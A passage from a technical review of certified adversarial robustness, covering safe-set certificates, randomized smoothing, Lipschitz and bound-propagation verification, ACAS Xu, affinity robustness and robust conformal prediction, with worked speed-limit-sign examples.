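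They report much larger gains for recognising 1,172 speakers by voice, with speakers grouped by gender. For women at σ = 0.025, the average radius rose from 0.123 to 0.255, which is more than ten times σ. Proving a radius this large at the usual 0.1 per cent error rate would take about 7 × 10²⁴ unanimous votes, so the figure can't be an ordinary sampled certificate.

The method for narrowing the labels may contribute to the problem. It discards the labels outside the group and rescales the remaining class probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a group contains two labels with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10. With σ = 0.5, the first provably stays ahead of the second up to a radius of 0.189. Rescaling changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and raises the radius to 0.337, which the original votes don't support. A sound alternative is to make the base classifier choose among the group's labels on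 every noisy copy and count those votes.

Their tests with actual attacks gave mixed results. Dividing CIFAR-10 into living and non-living things raised accuracy under attack from 38.8 to 45.5 per cent. On handwritten digits, with groups made by clustering a network's internal representations, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 84.7 per cent.

### Coarser labels for uncertain pixels

Segmentation labels every pixel of a picture, and many pixels get no certificate, often because the votes split between related classes. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) give such pixels a coarser label rather than none, such as "vehicle" when the votes split between "car" and "truck".

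The algorithm first averages each pixel's label scores over a small batch of noisy copies of the image. The closer the two highest averages at a pixel, the coarser the label it will use there. It then draws fresh copies, converts each vote to the chosen level, and tests whether the leading label's probability exceeds a threshold τ. All the pixels that pass have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). The algorithm returns the group's name, so it doesn't have to choose a label within the group afterward.

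An attack may also change which level the algorithm chooses. The stated guarantee doesn't cover this because it assumes the levels are fixed. But if "vehicle" passes the test on the clean image, it keeps more than half of the votes after any attack within the radius. Any label that passes on the attacked image also has more than half, so some votes must count for both. In a tree of labels, that means one contains the other. So the attack may change the answer to "car" or to something broader than "vehicle", but not to "road".

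A coarse label is easier to certify but contains less information. Anani and colleagues measure this loss with a score for each correctly certified pixel. If there are N fine classes and the label covers G of them, the score is

1 − log G / log N.

A fine label scores 1, and a label that covers every class scores 0. Among the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, "human" covers "person" and "rider" and scores 0.76. For the speed-limit sign, the answer "50 or 30" would score 0.5. Refused and wrongly labelled pixels score nothing. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.34, the averages over 200 pictures from each collection were:

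| | Cityscapes (19 classes) | COCO-Stuff (171 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels refused, fine labels only | 26% | 45% |
| Pixels refused, coarser labels allowed | 15% | 32% |
| Information score, fine labels only | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Information score, coarser labels allowed | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Refusals fall a good deal, while the information score rises only slightly. The score also counts classes without measuring whether the lost distinction matters. One of the hierarchies groups grass, mountain and sky under "nature", although a vehicle leaving the road can drive only on the grass. A hierarchy based on meaning therefore can't serve as a list of safe sets until somebody has checked whether confusing the classes in each group could cause harm.

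### Free text and predicted paths

Merging is unavoidable when a system can produce almost unlimited outputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about images. If every differently worded answer counts as its own class, the votes hardly ever agree, which the researchers say makes smoothing "essentially useless". They have a second language model sort the answers into harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning, and then count the votes for each group.

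They acknowledge that the vote between harmful and harmless returns only a verdict, but a user who asked a question needs an answer. Adding the group vote's second step would solve this, because the system could then return one of the answers that the sorting model judged harmless.

The sorting model also makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the model is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose instead that it passes 20 per cent of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If 55 per cent of the answers are really harmless, it will label 64 per cent harmless. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.179, although the true share of harmless answers supports only 0.063. The certificate is still correct about the sorting model's verdict, but it overstates the protection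 against answers that are really harmful.

For predicted paths, the groups can be regions of space. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) predict where a pedestrian will walk over the next 4.8 seconds from the previous 3.2 seconds. They add noise to the recorded positions and check whether the predictions from each noisy copy stay within an average distance s of the pedestrian's actual path. If they do with probability p, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), as in a group vote. In one scene at σ = 0.3, the predictor AgentFormer got no certificate at s = 2 metres, a radius of 0.25 at 3 metres and 0.70 at 5 metres. A wider region is easier to certify, but a prediction that may be 5 metres off is of little use to a driver at a crossing.

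Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that most noisy predictions stay close to the true path, but not that the path the system returns does. In the test above, the system returns its most central prediction. If slightly more than half of the predictions lie within 2 metres of the true path and the rest are far off to one side, the most central one may lie outside the 2 metres. A group vote avoids this by picking its answer from inside the winning group, but a moving car can't do that because the group depends on a path that the pedestrian hasn't walked yet. The method can therefore assess a predictor on recorded data, but it can't certify a prediction on the road.

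Averaging the predictions would be worse than voting on them. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that may turn left at a junction ahead of another vehicle or wait for it to pass. The average of the two predictions is a manoeuvre that no driver would choose. Likewise, if a drone can fly around an obstacle on either side, the average of the two routes may go through it.

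Their method sorts the noisy predictions into clusters, averages each cluster, and returns one of the averages at random, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. They use the shift bound to calculate a minimum probability that the output lies in one of several chosen regions under any perturbation up to a given size. In a simulated drone task, the method caused 90 per cent fewer collisions than the best previous smoothing method, which averages all the predictions. The acceptable outputs can therefore form separate regions, but the guarantee is weaker than a safe-set certificate because even a perfect estimate leaves some chance that the returned path lies outside all of them.

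## Safe-set certificates without random noise

The certificates in the last two sections apply to votes over noisy copies of an input, and sampling those votes always leaves some chance of error. A developer can prove a similar guarantee about the network itself, without noise, either by limiting how fast its scores can change or by bounding the scores over a region of inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes networks with a limited rate of change, along with smoothing, as the current best for ℓ2 perturbations.

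### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Write f_s and f_u for the scores of a safe class s and an unsafe class u at the input x. Suppose the difference f_s − f_u can change by at most K_su per unit of perturbation. If s leads at x, then u cannot overtake it within a distance of

(f_s − f_u) / K_su,

because the lead has to shrink to zero first. An invariance certificate takes the smallest of these distances between the top class and every other class. For a safe set, only the unsafe classes count, and each of them needs just one safe class that stays ahead of it:

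R = the minimum over unsafe u of the maximum over safe s of (f_s − f_u) / K_su.

This proves the matched-class condition.

Suppose a network is shown a 50 sign and gives scores of 3.0 to label 50, 2.9 to 30, 1.5 to 80 and 1.0 to 100, and K_su is 2 for every pair. Label 30 might overtake 50 at a distance of 0.1/2, so the invariance radius is 0.05. Label 80 cannot overtake 50 before 1.5/2 = 0.75, and 100 cannot before 2.0/2 = 1.0. The safe-set radius is therefore 0.75, fifteen times as large. Doubling all the scores would also double K_su, so the radii don't depend on the scale of the scores.

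A cruder certificate limits how fast each score can change separately, and assumes that the top score falls and all the others rise at their maximum rates. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) calls this conservative and instead limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. In most networks, each score is a weighted sum of the same final-layer features, so two classes with similar weights have a small K_su. Limiting the difference therefore helps similar classes most, so grouping them in a safe set gains somewhat less than the scores alone suggest.

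When K_su varies between pairs, it can matter which safe class the proof matches with which unsafe class. Take a toy network whose input is a single number, and let t be the change an attacker makes to it:

| Label | 50 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.0 | 2.9 + 6t | 1.5 + 4t | 1.0 + 2t |

K_su is 4 for the pairs (50, 80) and (30, 100), and 2 for (30, 80) and (50, 100). Label 50 alone provably stays ahead of both unsafe labels up to a distance of 0.375, and label 30 alone up to 0.475. Matching 80 with 30 and 100 with 50 raises the certified distance to 0.70. Comparing each unsafe score with the average of the two safe scores, much as the pooled bound does for votes, raises it to 1.45. In fact, no attack can succeed at any distance, since 50 beats both unsafe labels when t is negative and 30 beats them when t is positive. A limit on the rate of change cannot show this because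 it does not account for direction.

Finding a good value for K_su is the hard part. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so developers usually multiply the limits for the separate layers. Hu and colleagues warn that this product can be so far above the true constant that the radius almost vanishes. The product assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can, which rarely happens in an ordinary network. They therefore use layers that preserve lengths, which keeps the product at 1. If a network's list of scores can move no further than its input does, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of input change. The radii for the sign would then be 0.07 and 1.06.

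A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true radius. If an attack reaches an unsafe label at distance 0.9 and the certificate extends to 0.75, the true radius is between 0.75 and 0.9.

### Bounding the scores over a region

Bound propagation follows all the permitted inputs through the network at once. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each input number lies within ε of the value received. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers. To find the lowest possible sum, the method takes the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit then turns negative values into zero. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every score.

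Such ranges don't account for scores moving together. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, the score for 50 is h + 0.5, and the score for 80 is h. The ranges overlap, but the score for 50 is always 0.5 higher. Better methods keep each bound as a linear function of earlier values and bound the score difference directly, so that h cancels out.

A ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doesn't fit this scheme, because its graph has a bend. The method encloses the graph in a simpler shape, as Zhang and Evans do in training. The enclosure also contains values the network can't produce, so a true property may remain unproved. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as positive and negative inputs to the unit, and bounds each case separately.

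Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the standard way to write down what a verifier should prove. The developer describes a counterexample as a list of alternatives, each made up of one or more inequalities, and the verifier tries to show that no permitted input satisfies any of them. For invariance, the alternatives are that 30, 80 or 100 scores at least as high as 50. For the safe set {50, 30}, there are two alternatives:

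- f_80 ≥ f_50 and f_80 ≥ f_30
- f_100 ≥ f_50 and f_100 ≥ f_30

Ruling out both proves the pointwise condition, the weakest of the three. Existing verifiers can therefore check safe sets without modification. One of the competition's benchmarks, for object detection, already accepts several outputs similarly, requiring only that at least one predicted box still locates the object.

Branch and bound suits this condition. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when a counterexample must satisfy several inequalities at once, refuting one of them is enough to finish a branch. The refuted inequality may differ from branch to branch. In the toy network, a verifier can prove that no attack succeeds by splitting the inputs at t = 0 and using label 50 on one side and label 30 on the other.

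Network size is still the main obstacle. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on combining branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main part of the competition and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. But the image transformers among the benchmarks had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the attacker could change each pixel value by only one brightness level. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel.

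These certificates have no statistical error, but they can still be wrong. Three of the seven tools gave some incorrect answers or failed to supply a required counterexample. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently.

### Relaxed top-K and affinity robustness

Leino and Fredrikson used the Lipschitz certificate to guarantee groups of labels, as in the satellite pictures of highways. Let F^k(x) be the set of the k highest-scoring labels at x. A classifier is top-k robust at x if this set is the same at every permitted input, even if the order of the labels' scores changes.

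A larger k doesn't always make the guarantee easier to meet. If one label is far ahead and the next two are almost tied, the top-1 set is stable but the top-2 set is not. Relaxed top-K robustness therefore requires only that the classifier be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K. (This K is a number of labels and is unrelated to K_su.) Affinity robustness adds a list of affinity sets, groups of labels that the developer allows to appear together. At least one F^k(x) must stay fixed and lie inside one of these groups.

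With the scores of 3.0, 2.9, 1.5 and 1.0 and K_su = 2, the sign has these radii:

| k | Set that must stay fixed | Closest rivals | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 and 30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 50, 30 | 30 and 80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 50, 30, 80 | 80 and 100 | 0.25 |

The relaxed top-3 radius is the largest of the three, 0.70. The affinity radius is also 0.70 if {50, 30} is an affinity set.

Leino and Fredrikson's networks work at one fixed radius ε and refuse any input they cannot certify. For each k, the network computes

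m_k = the minimum of f_j − f_i − εK_ji, over labels j in F^k(x) and labels i outside it.

The margin m_k is the smallest lead that any label in the set is sure to keep over any label outside it. Let m be the largest m_k for k up to K. For affinity robustness, m is taken only over those k for which F^k(x) fits inside an affinity set. The network then gives refusal its own score, equal to the top score minus m, and refuses if this exceeds the top score.

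At ε = 0.3, the value for k = 1 is 3.0 − 2.9 − 0.6 = −0.5. A network that must guarantee a single label scores refusal at 3.5, above the top label's 3.0, so it refuses. For k = 2, the value is 2.9 − 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.8, so a relaxed network scores refusal at only 2.2 and answers. Because refusal is scored like any other label, ordinary training methods can penalise it.

Leino and Fredrikson tested on three image datasets at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 ready-made groups of five, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. For EuroSAT, their first grouping lets any class appear with "highway" and "river", and the second also lets the two crop classes appear together.

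| Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Refused | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, single label | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT, first grouping | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT, second grouping | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| EuroSAT, relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100, single label | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100, groups of five | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
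| CIFAR-100, relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, single label | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Each type of guarantee has its own success criterion, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable. A single-label network succeeds if it certifies the correct label. An affinity network succeeds if the correct label belongs to a certified set that fits inside an affinity set. A relaxed top-K network succeeds if the correct label belongs to its largest certified set.

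The last criterion is lenient. On the speed-limit sign at ε = 0.2, the network can certify both {50, 30} and {50, 30, 80}. If the sign showed 80, the result would count as a success, even though the network predicts 50 and the certificate for {50, 30} proves that no permitted perturbation could change the prediction to 80. The affinity criterion is also lenient on EuroSAT, where every affinity set contains "highway". A highway picture can therefore count as a success even if an attacker could make the network predict "forest".

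A picture that the network neither refused nor got right received a guaranteed set without the correct label. On the satellite pictures of EuroSAT, the relaxation clearly helped: the share of such pictures fell from 4.7 per cent with a single label to 1.9 per cent with relaxed top-3. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share doubled from 13.7 to 27.6 per cent with relaxed top-5. Refusals there fell by 19.2 percentage points but successes rose by only 5.3, so the relaxation mostly replaced refusals with guaranteed sets that lacked the correct label. However, the single-label figures come from an earlier paper, and the training may have differed.

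Some of the improvement comes from the training, not just from the easier criterion. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a single-label guarantee to 5 per cent of the pictures that the single-label network had refused. It also learned much of the grouping without being trained on it, since the sets for 78 per cent of its certified pictures each lay inside one of the 20 groups. Leino and Fredrikson estimate that refusing the other 22 per cent as well would have raised its refusal rate from 56 to about 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the network trained with the groups.

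Better networks have since brought larger gains than these relaxations did. At the same radius, Hu and colleagues certified a single label for 44.1 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures and 35.0 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet pictures in 2026. Both figures exceed the relaxed results of 2021, even though certifying a single label is a stricter criterion. With extra synthetic training pictures and a network of 512 million parameters, they reached 55.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10.

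Larger radii remain difficult to certify. At three times the radius, the CIFAR-10 figure falls to 55.8 per cent. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 0.141 and 1, and their accuracy without attack was 57.0 and 41.0 per cent respectively. A developer could also compute safe-set radii from these newer networks' scores, and the gain would depend on how often the closest rival is a safe label.

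### Affinity robustness asks for more than a safe label

If some F^k(x) stays fixed inside S, the top label always belongs to S, so an affinity certificate is also a safe-set certificate. The reverse does not hold. Let S = {50, 30}, and suppose the attacker can choose between only two rankings, from highest to lowest score:

- 50, 100, 30, 80
- 30, 100, 50, 80

The top label is safe in both cases, but the top-1 set changes from {50} to {30}, and the top-2 set changes from {50, 100} to {30, 100}. The top-3 set stays fixed but contains 100, which is outside S. No top-k set both stays fixed and lies inside S, so affinity robustness fails even though the car would never speed.

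Affinity robustness and safe-set certificates also differ in radius. Affinity robustness requires every label in the set to keep a higher score than every label outside it, while a safe-set certificate requires this only of the set's highest-scoring label. For the sign, the stricter affinity requirement reduces the radius from 0.75 to 0.70.

When K_su is the same for every pair, the affinity radius is at least 1/m of the safe-set radius, where m is the number of safe labels that score higher than the first unsafe one. This is because the safe-set radius depends on the sum of the m gaps between neighbouring scores, from the top label down to that unsafe label, and the affinity radius depends on the largest of these gaps. The worst case is equal gaps, as with two safe labels and scores of 3.0, 2.25, 1.5 and 1.0, where the affinity radius is 0.375 and the safe-set radius is 0.75.

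In return, the network can output a list, such as "50 or 30", that an attacker cannot change. This is useful if a person or another component will choose from the list, but not if a car acts on the top label alone.

### Aircraft that must not turn the wrong way

Engineers specified safe outputs for collision avoidance before anyone proposed them for image classifiers under attack. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe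 the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier and tested it on ten properties of these networks. Several are safe-set promises, except that they cover a whole range of flight situations and not just small changes to one input. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the inequalities reverse. The times below are totals over all the networks for which the verifier reached an answer:

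| Situation | Acceptable advisories | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | any turn | 42 | proof | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | any turn | 42 | proof | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | proof | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | clear of conflict, weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours |
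| Large vertical separation | all except strong turns | 1 | none in time | – |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The last property was hard partly because it covered intruders at every angle and heading.

Experts can misjudge what to forbid even when a network has only five outputs, as they did with another property. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

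Verification has become much faster since then. The 2025 competition included 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists times of about one to thirty seconds for most individual checks, depending on the tool. Without any splitting, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* proves the two properties about an intruder straight ahead and a third property on which Reluplex had timed out for four networks. But its tightest bounds take more than four minutes each to compute.

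### DeepSafe and the one-pass certificate

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched for regions in which an ACAS Xu network avoids particular wrong advisories. They motivated the idea with traffic lights, where a car must never confuse red and green, but reading green as yellow may be tolerable.

The method starts from about 2.7 million inputs with known labels and divides them into clusters until every cluster has only one label. Each cluster gives a region around its centre. For each wrong label, Reluplex searches the region for an input on which that label scores at least as well as the correct one. If none exists, the region is safe against that label. Together, these checks prove the fixed-class condition for a safe set containing every label not yet ruled out. A failed check doesn't mean that the network outputs the wrong label being checked, since a third label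 might score better.

They checked the 40 densest clusters with a limit of 12 hours each. The network was safe against every wrong label in 18 clusters and against some of them in 9 more, where the remaining checks ran out of time. In 3 clusters no check finished, and in 6 the verifier found inputs that broke the condition, which leaves 4 clusters unexplained. A follow-up paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), reports 125 completely safe regions and 52 that are safe against specific labels. Allowing partial guarantees therefore increased the number of usable regions by about 40 per cent.

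The proven regions are smaller than the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters by straight-line distance, but Reluplex cannot encode that distance, so they checked the ℓ1 ball with the same radius. With five inputs, the ℓ1 ball has only about 5 per cent of the volume of the straight-line (ℓ2) ball. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest a monitor that takes fail-safe action whenever an input falls outside the proven regions.

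Leino and Fredrikson used ACAS Xu to show how quickly their certificate can be computed. They trained an affinity network on random inputs labelled by one of the public ACAS Xu networks, with each pair of neighbouring advisories as an affinity set. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.01, the network was correct and certified on 74.9 per cent of inputs and refused 19.5 per cent. Certifying a whole batch takes one pass through the network, which takes milliseconds. They compare this with the average of 7.6 hours that DeepSafe took for each region it certified.

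The comparison is not entirely fair, because DeepSafe examined an existing network, whereas Leino and Fredrikson trained a new one to be easy to certify. Their certificate does not apply to the original network, and the new network's accuracy on the original's labels was only 85.8 per cent. Their radius also seems much smaller, since one of the regions that Păsăreanu and colleagues describe has an ℓ1 radius of 0.28, which would contain an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.125 if both papers scale the inputs in the same way.

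The two methods also prove different properties. Leino and Fredrikson describe DeepSafe's property as allowing the advisory to move one step to the left or right, but Gopinath and colleagues define it as ruling out a specific label. This matters for safety because "weak left" and "clear of conflict" are neighbours, so an attacker could change "weak left" to "clear of conflict" without violating the affinity certificate. With an intruder straight ahead, the drone would then stop turning away.

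## Choosing the safe set when the true label is unknown

In the speed-limit example, the safe set {50, 30} depends on knowing that the photograph shows a 50 sign. Each test picture has a true label y, which selects the row of the cost matrix that defines the safe set. A car on the road has only the picture, so it can't select the row this way.

Test results still give a lower bound on how often the classifier will be safe in use. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified accuracy on clean inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, provided that such attacks don't change what the input really shows. The same proof works with "safe" in place of "correct". If 70 per cent of test signs have a safe-set certificate at radius 0.3, then about 70 per cent or more of similar signs on the road will get a safe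 reading under any attack within that radius. But the car can't determine whether a particular sign is one of them.

When the classifier is in use, a certificate for a single sign must therefore work without the true label. Leino and Fredrikson criticise the earlier top-k certificates for relying on that label, since the evaluation of those certificates counts a picture as certified when its true label stays among the top k. They argue that using the predicted label instead would defeat the purpose of a top-k answer, which is to allow that any of the k labels may be right.

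### One set for the whole situation

The simplest solution is to choose the safe set using information other than the image. If a map shows that the car is in a town where no limit exceeds 50, the set is {50, 30} for every sign there. Similarly, the ACAS Xu properties list the acceptable advisories for each flight situation.

If the safe set is fixed, the car can avoid unsafe labels without a certificate by rejecting any label outside the set. A certificate on the clean picture guarantees that no attack within the radius can cause such a rejection.

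A fixed set has to cover every sign in the town, so it allows the classifier to read a 30 sign as 50. The set is also only as reliable as the situational information used to choose it, so an attacker who falsifies the car's position can change the set without touching the sign.

### The direction problem

A more precise method chooses the set according to the predicted label. However, when costs are unequal, putting the predicted label in place of y and reading off its row of the cost matrix gives the wrong set.

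Suppose a car's reading of a speed-limit sign is unsafe only if it is above the true limit. The car receives a picture x′, which an attacker may have altered by up to r, and reads it as c. The car can certify only around x′, so it has to reason from the received picture back to the original. An invariance certificate works equally well in both directions, but safety isn't symmetric, because reading an 80 sign as 50 is safe and reading a 50 sign as 80 is unsafe.

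The true labels y that would make the car's answer c unsafe are those with C_yc > 0, in column c of the cost matrix, not row c. If the classifier gives none of these labels to any picture within r of x′, it wouldn't give one to the original either. The answer c is then safe, assuming the classifier would have labeled the original correctly.

| Label read | Nearby labels to rule out (column) | Labels that the row would rule out |
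|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 50, 80, 100 |
| 50 | 30 | 80, 100 |
| 80 | 30, 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 30, 50, 80 | none |

The row is backwards in every case. With it, the car would accept any reading of 100 without a check, although that is the most dangerous reading, and would need the most proof for a reading of 30, which is always safe under this rule.

For a smoothed classifier, the column radius comes from the usual formula, with the probability of the label read, p_c, as the first term and the highest probability among the labels to rule out as the second. Suppose the received picture has class probabilities of 0.60 for 80, 0.30 for 50, 0.08 for 30 and 0.02 for 100, with σ = 0.5. In the row, the only label to rule out is 100, which gives a radius of 0.577. In the column, the most probable label to rule out is 50, which gives a radius of 0.194. If attackers can make changes of up to 0.4, the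 reading of 80 passes the row certificate even though the original may have been a 50 sign.

The direction also matters for the photograph with probabilities of 0.45 for 50, 0.40 for 30, 0.10 for 80 and 0.05 for 100. On a test bench, where the photograph is known to be a clean picture of a 50 sign, the safe-set radius of 0.289 is the size of attack it can withstand. A car that receives the same picture must rule out that the original was a 30 sign. Since the probabilities for 50 and 30 are close, the column radius is only 0.032, the same as for invariance.

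The car can still use the larger certificate. Treating 50 and 30 together proved that the classifier labels every picture within 0.383 of the photograph as either 50 or 30. If the photograph is the picture the car received, and the original is within that distance, then the classifier also labels the original 50 or 30. This narrows down what the sign may have been, although it doesn't show that both labels are acceptable. A car that drives at 30 is within the limit in both cases.

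These results depend on the rule that low readings are harmless. Under that rule, an attacker could make the car read every sign as 30 and still pass every check. Gao and colleagues' German severity table rates misreading 80 as 30 as a severe error, so a car using that table would have to rule out a reading of 80 for any nearby image whenever it reads 30.

The set of perturbations can also be asymmetric. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who inserts words into a text. Recovering the original means removing words from the received text, so the defender has to certify against deletions, not insertions. For ℓ2 distance, the attacker's and defender's perturbation sets are the same.

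### Groups of interchangeable labels

Affinity sets avoid the direction problem because they are symmetric. If the developer lets forest pass as highway, highway may also pass as forest. Leino and Fredrikson's certificate proves that the top labels of the received picture and the original belong to the same affinity set, whatever the true label is.

Symmetry is also a limitation of groups, which suit mistakes that are equally tolerable in both directions, such as confusing a leopard with a jaguar. If the only unsafe mistake is reading a speed limit as higher than it is, no two speed limits can share a group, because the lower one could be read as the higher one.

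Relaxed top-K robustness uses the network's own ranking to determine the set, so it doesn't need a list of groups. Leino and Fredrikson describe it as the first top-K guarantee that developers can certify without the true label. But nobody has judged whether the labels in such a set are safe substitutes for one another.

### If the classifier misreads the clean picture

Column certificates and affinity sets connect the received label to the classifier's label for the original picture, not to the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the necessary assumption that the classifier labels the clean picture correctly. If the classifier reads a clean 50 sign as 80, that label can pass the column check and the car will speed even without an attack. *MRCert* warns that attackers can also exploit such errors to produce altered pictures with a wrong label and a valid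 certificate.

For speed limits, it is enough to assume that the classifier's reading of the original is safe, meaning no higher than the true limit, even if it is incorrect. The column certificate proves that the car's reading is no higher than the classifier's reading of the original, so under this assumption the car's reading is also safe.

This shortcut requires that if b is a safe answer for a, and c is a safe answer for b, then c is also a safe answer for a. Leino and Fredrikson's first grouping of satellite pictures doesn't meet this condition. In that grouping, highway is a safe answer for forest, and annual crop is a safe answer for highway, but annual crop is not a safe answer for forest.

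A certificate also requires more of the classifier in use than in a test. *MRCert* deals with patches, and a picture that already carries one patch has neighbours that carry two. To cover these as well, the method hides parts of the picture with up to four masks at once. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels on ImageNet, it classified 81.3 per cent of clean pictures correctly, and 57.8 per cent were both correctly classified and certified. For 38.7 per cent, the correct label and the certificate are both sure to survive any single patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an earlier masking method certifies a clean picture, it can never certify a patched version that it labels differently.

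Randomized smoothing has a similar gap between keeping the right label and keeping a certificate. An attack of size r can reduce the invariance radius by up to r, so a clean picture needs a radius of at least 2r to be guaranteed to keep a certificate of size r. In Cohen and colleagues' results, 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures are guaranteed to keep the right label against attacks of size 0.5, but only 37 per cent are guaranteed to keep a certificate that the system can act on.

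### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, without assuming that the classifier is right on clean inputs. It uses labelled data to decide how large the set must be.

Suppose a developer has 999 labelled photographs of signs that the network has not trained on, and records a score for each, such as the network's confidence in the true label. The 100th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, the system outputs every label that scores at or above the threshold. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 100 places, so the set misses the true label at most 10 per cent of the time. A poor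 classifier gives larger sets, but the guarantee still holds.

An attack breaks this argument because an altered picture no longer comes from the same source. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for every perturbation up to a given size. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, do this with a single noisy copy of each picture, in three steps:

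1. Add Gaussian noise once to every labelled picture and once to the incoming picture, and run the network on the noisy versions.
2. Raise the target. To guarantee 90 per cent against attacks of size r, set the threshold for a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) on unattacked pictures.
3. Output every label whose score reaches the threshold.

Step 2 relies on the shift bound. For one picture, let β be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. Under an attack of size r, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). This bound is a convex function of β, so its average over many pictures is at least its value at the average β. If the average β meets the raised target, the average probability under attack is therefore at least 90 per cent.

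With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the method gave these results for a 90 per cent guarantee (the second row follows from the formula in step 2):

| ℓ2 radius | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised target | 91.9% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Average number of labels in the set | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 10 |

At radius 0.75, the system returns all ten labels, which gives the user no information, apparently because Zargarbashi and colleagues set the threshold with too little labelled data. They used about 205 pictures (a tenth of 2,048), but the raised target at this radius requires at least about 370. More data would probably produce a smaller set, although they write that the amount doesn't affect final performance.

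The method processed 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a large network in under 3 minutes, while an earlier method, which needs 128 noisy copies to get sets of similar size, took nearly 6 hours. However, the faster method has a weaker guarantee. In the earlier methods, if the ordinary set for the clean picture contains the true label, the robust set for the attacked picture does too. With a single copy, this holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee.

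### From a list of candidates to an action

A conformal set lists labels that may be true, so it can't serve as a safe set, which lists acceptable answers. If the conformal set for a speed-limit sign is {50, 80}, answering 80 is unsafe because the true speed limit may be 50. A safe answer must be acceptable for every label in the conformal set, which again means checking the answer's column of the cost matrix.

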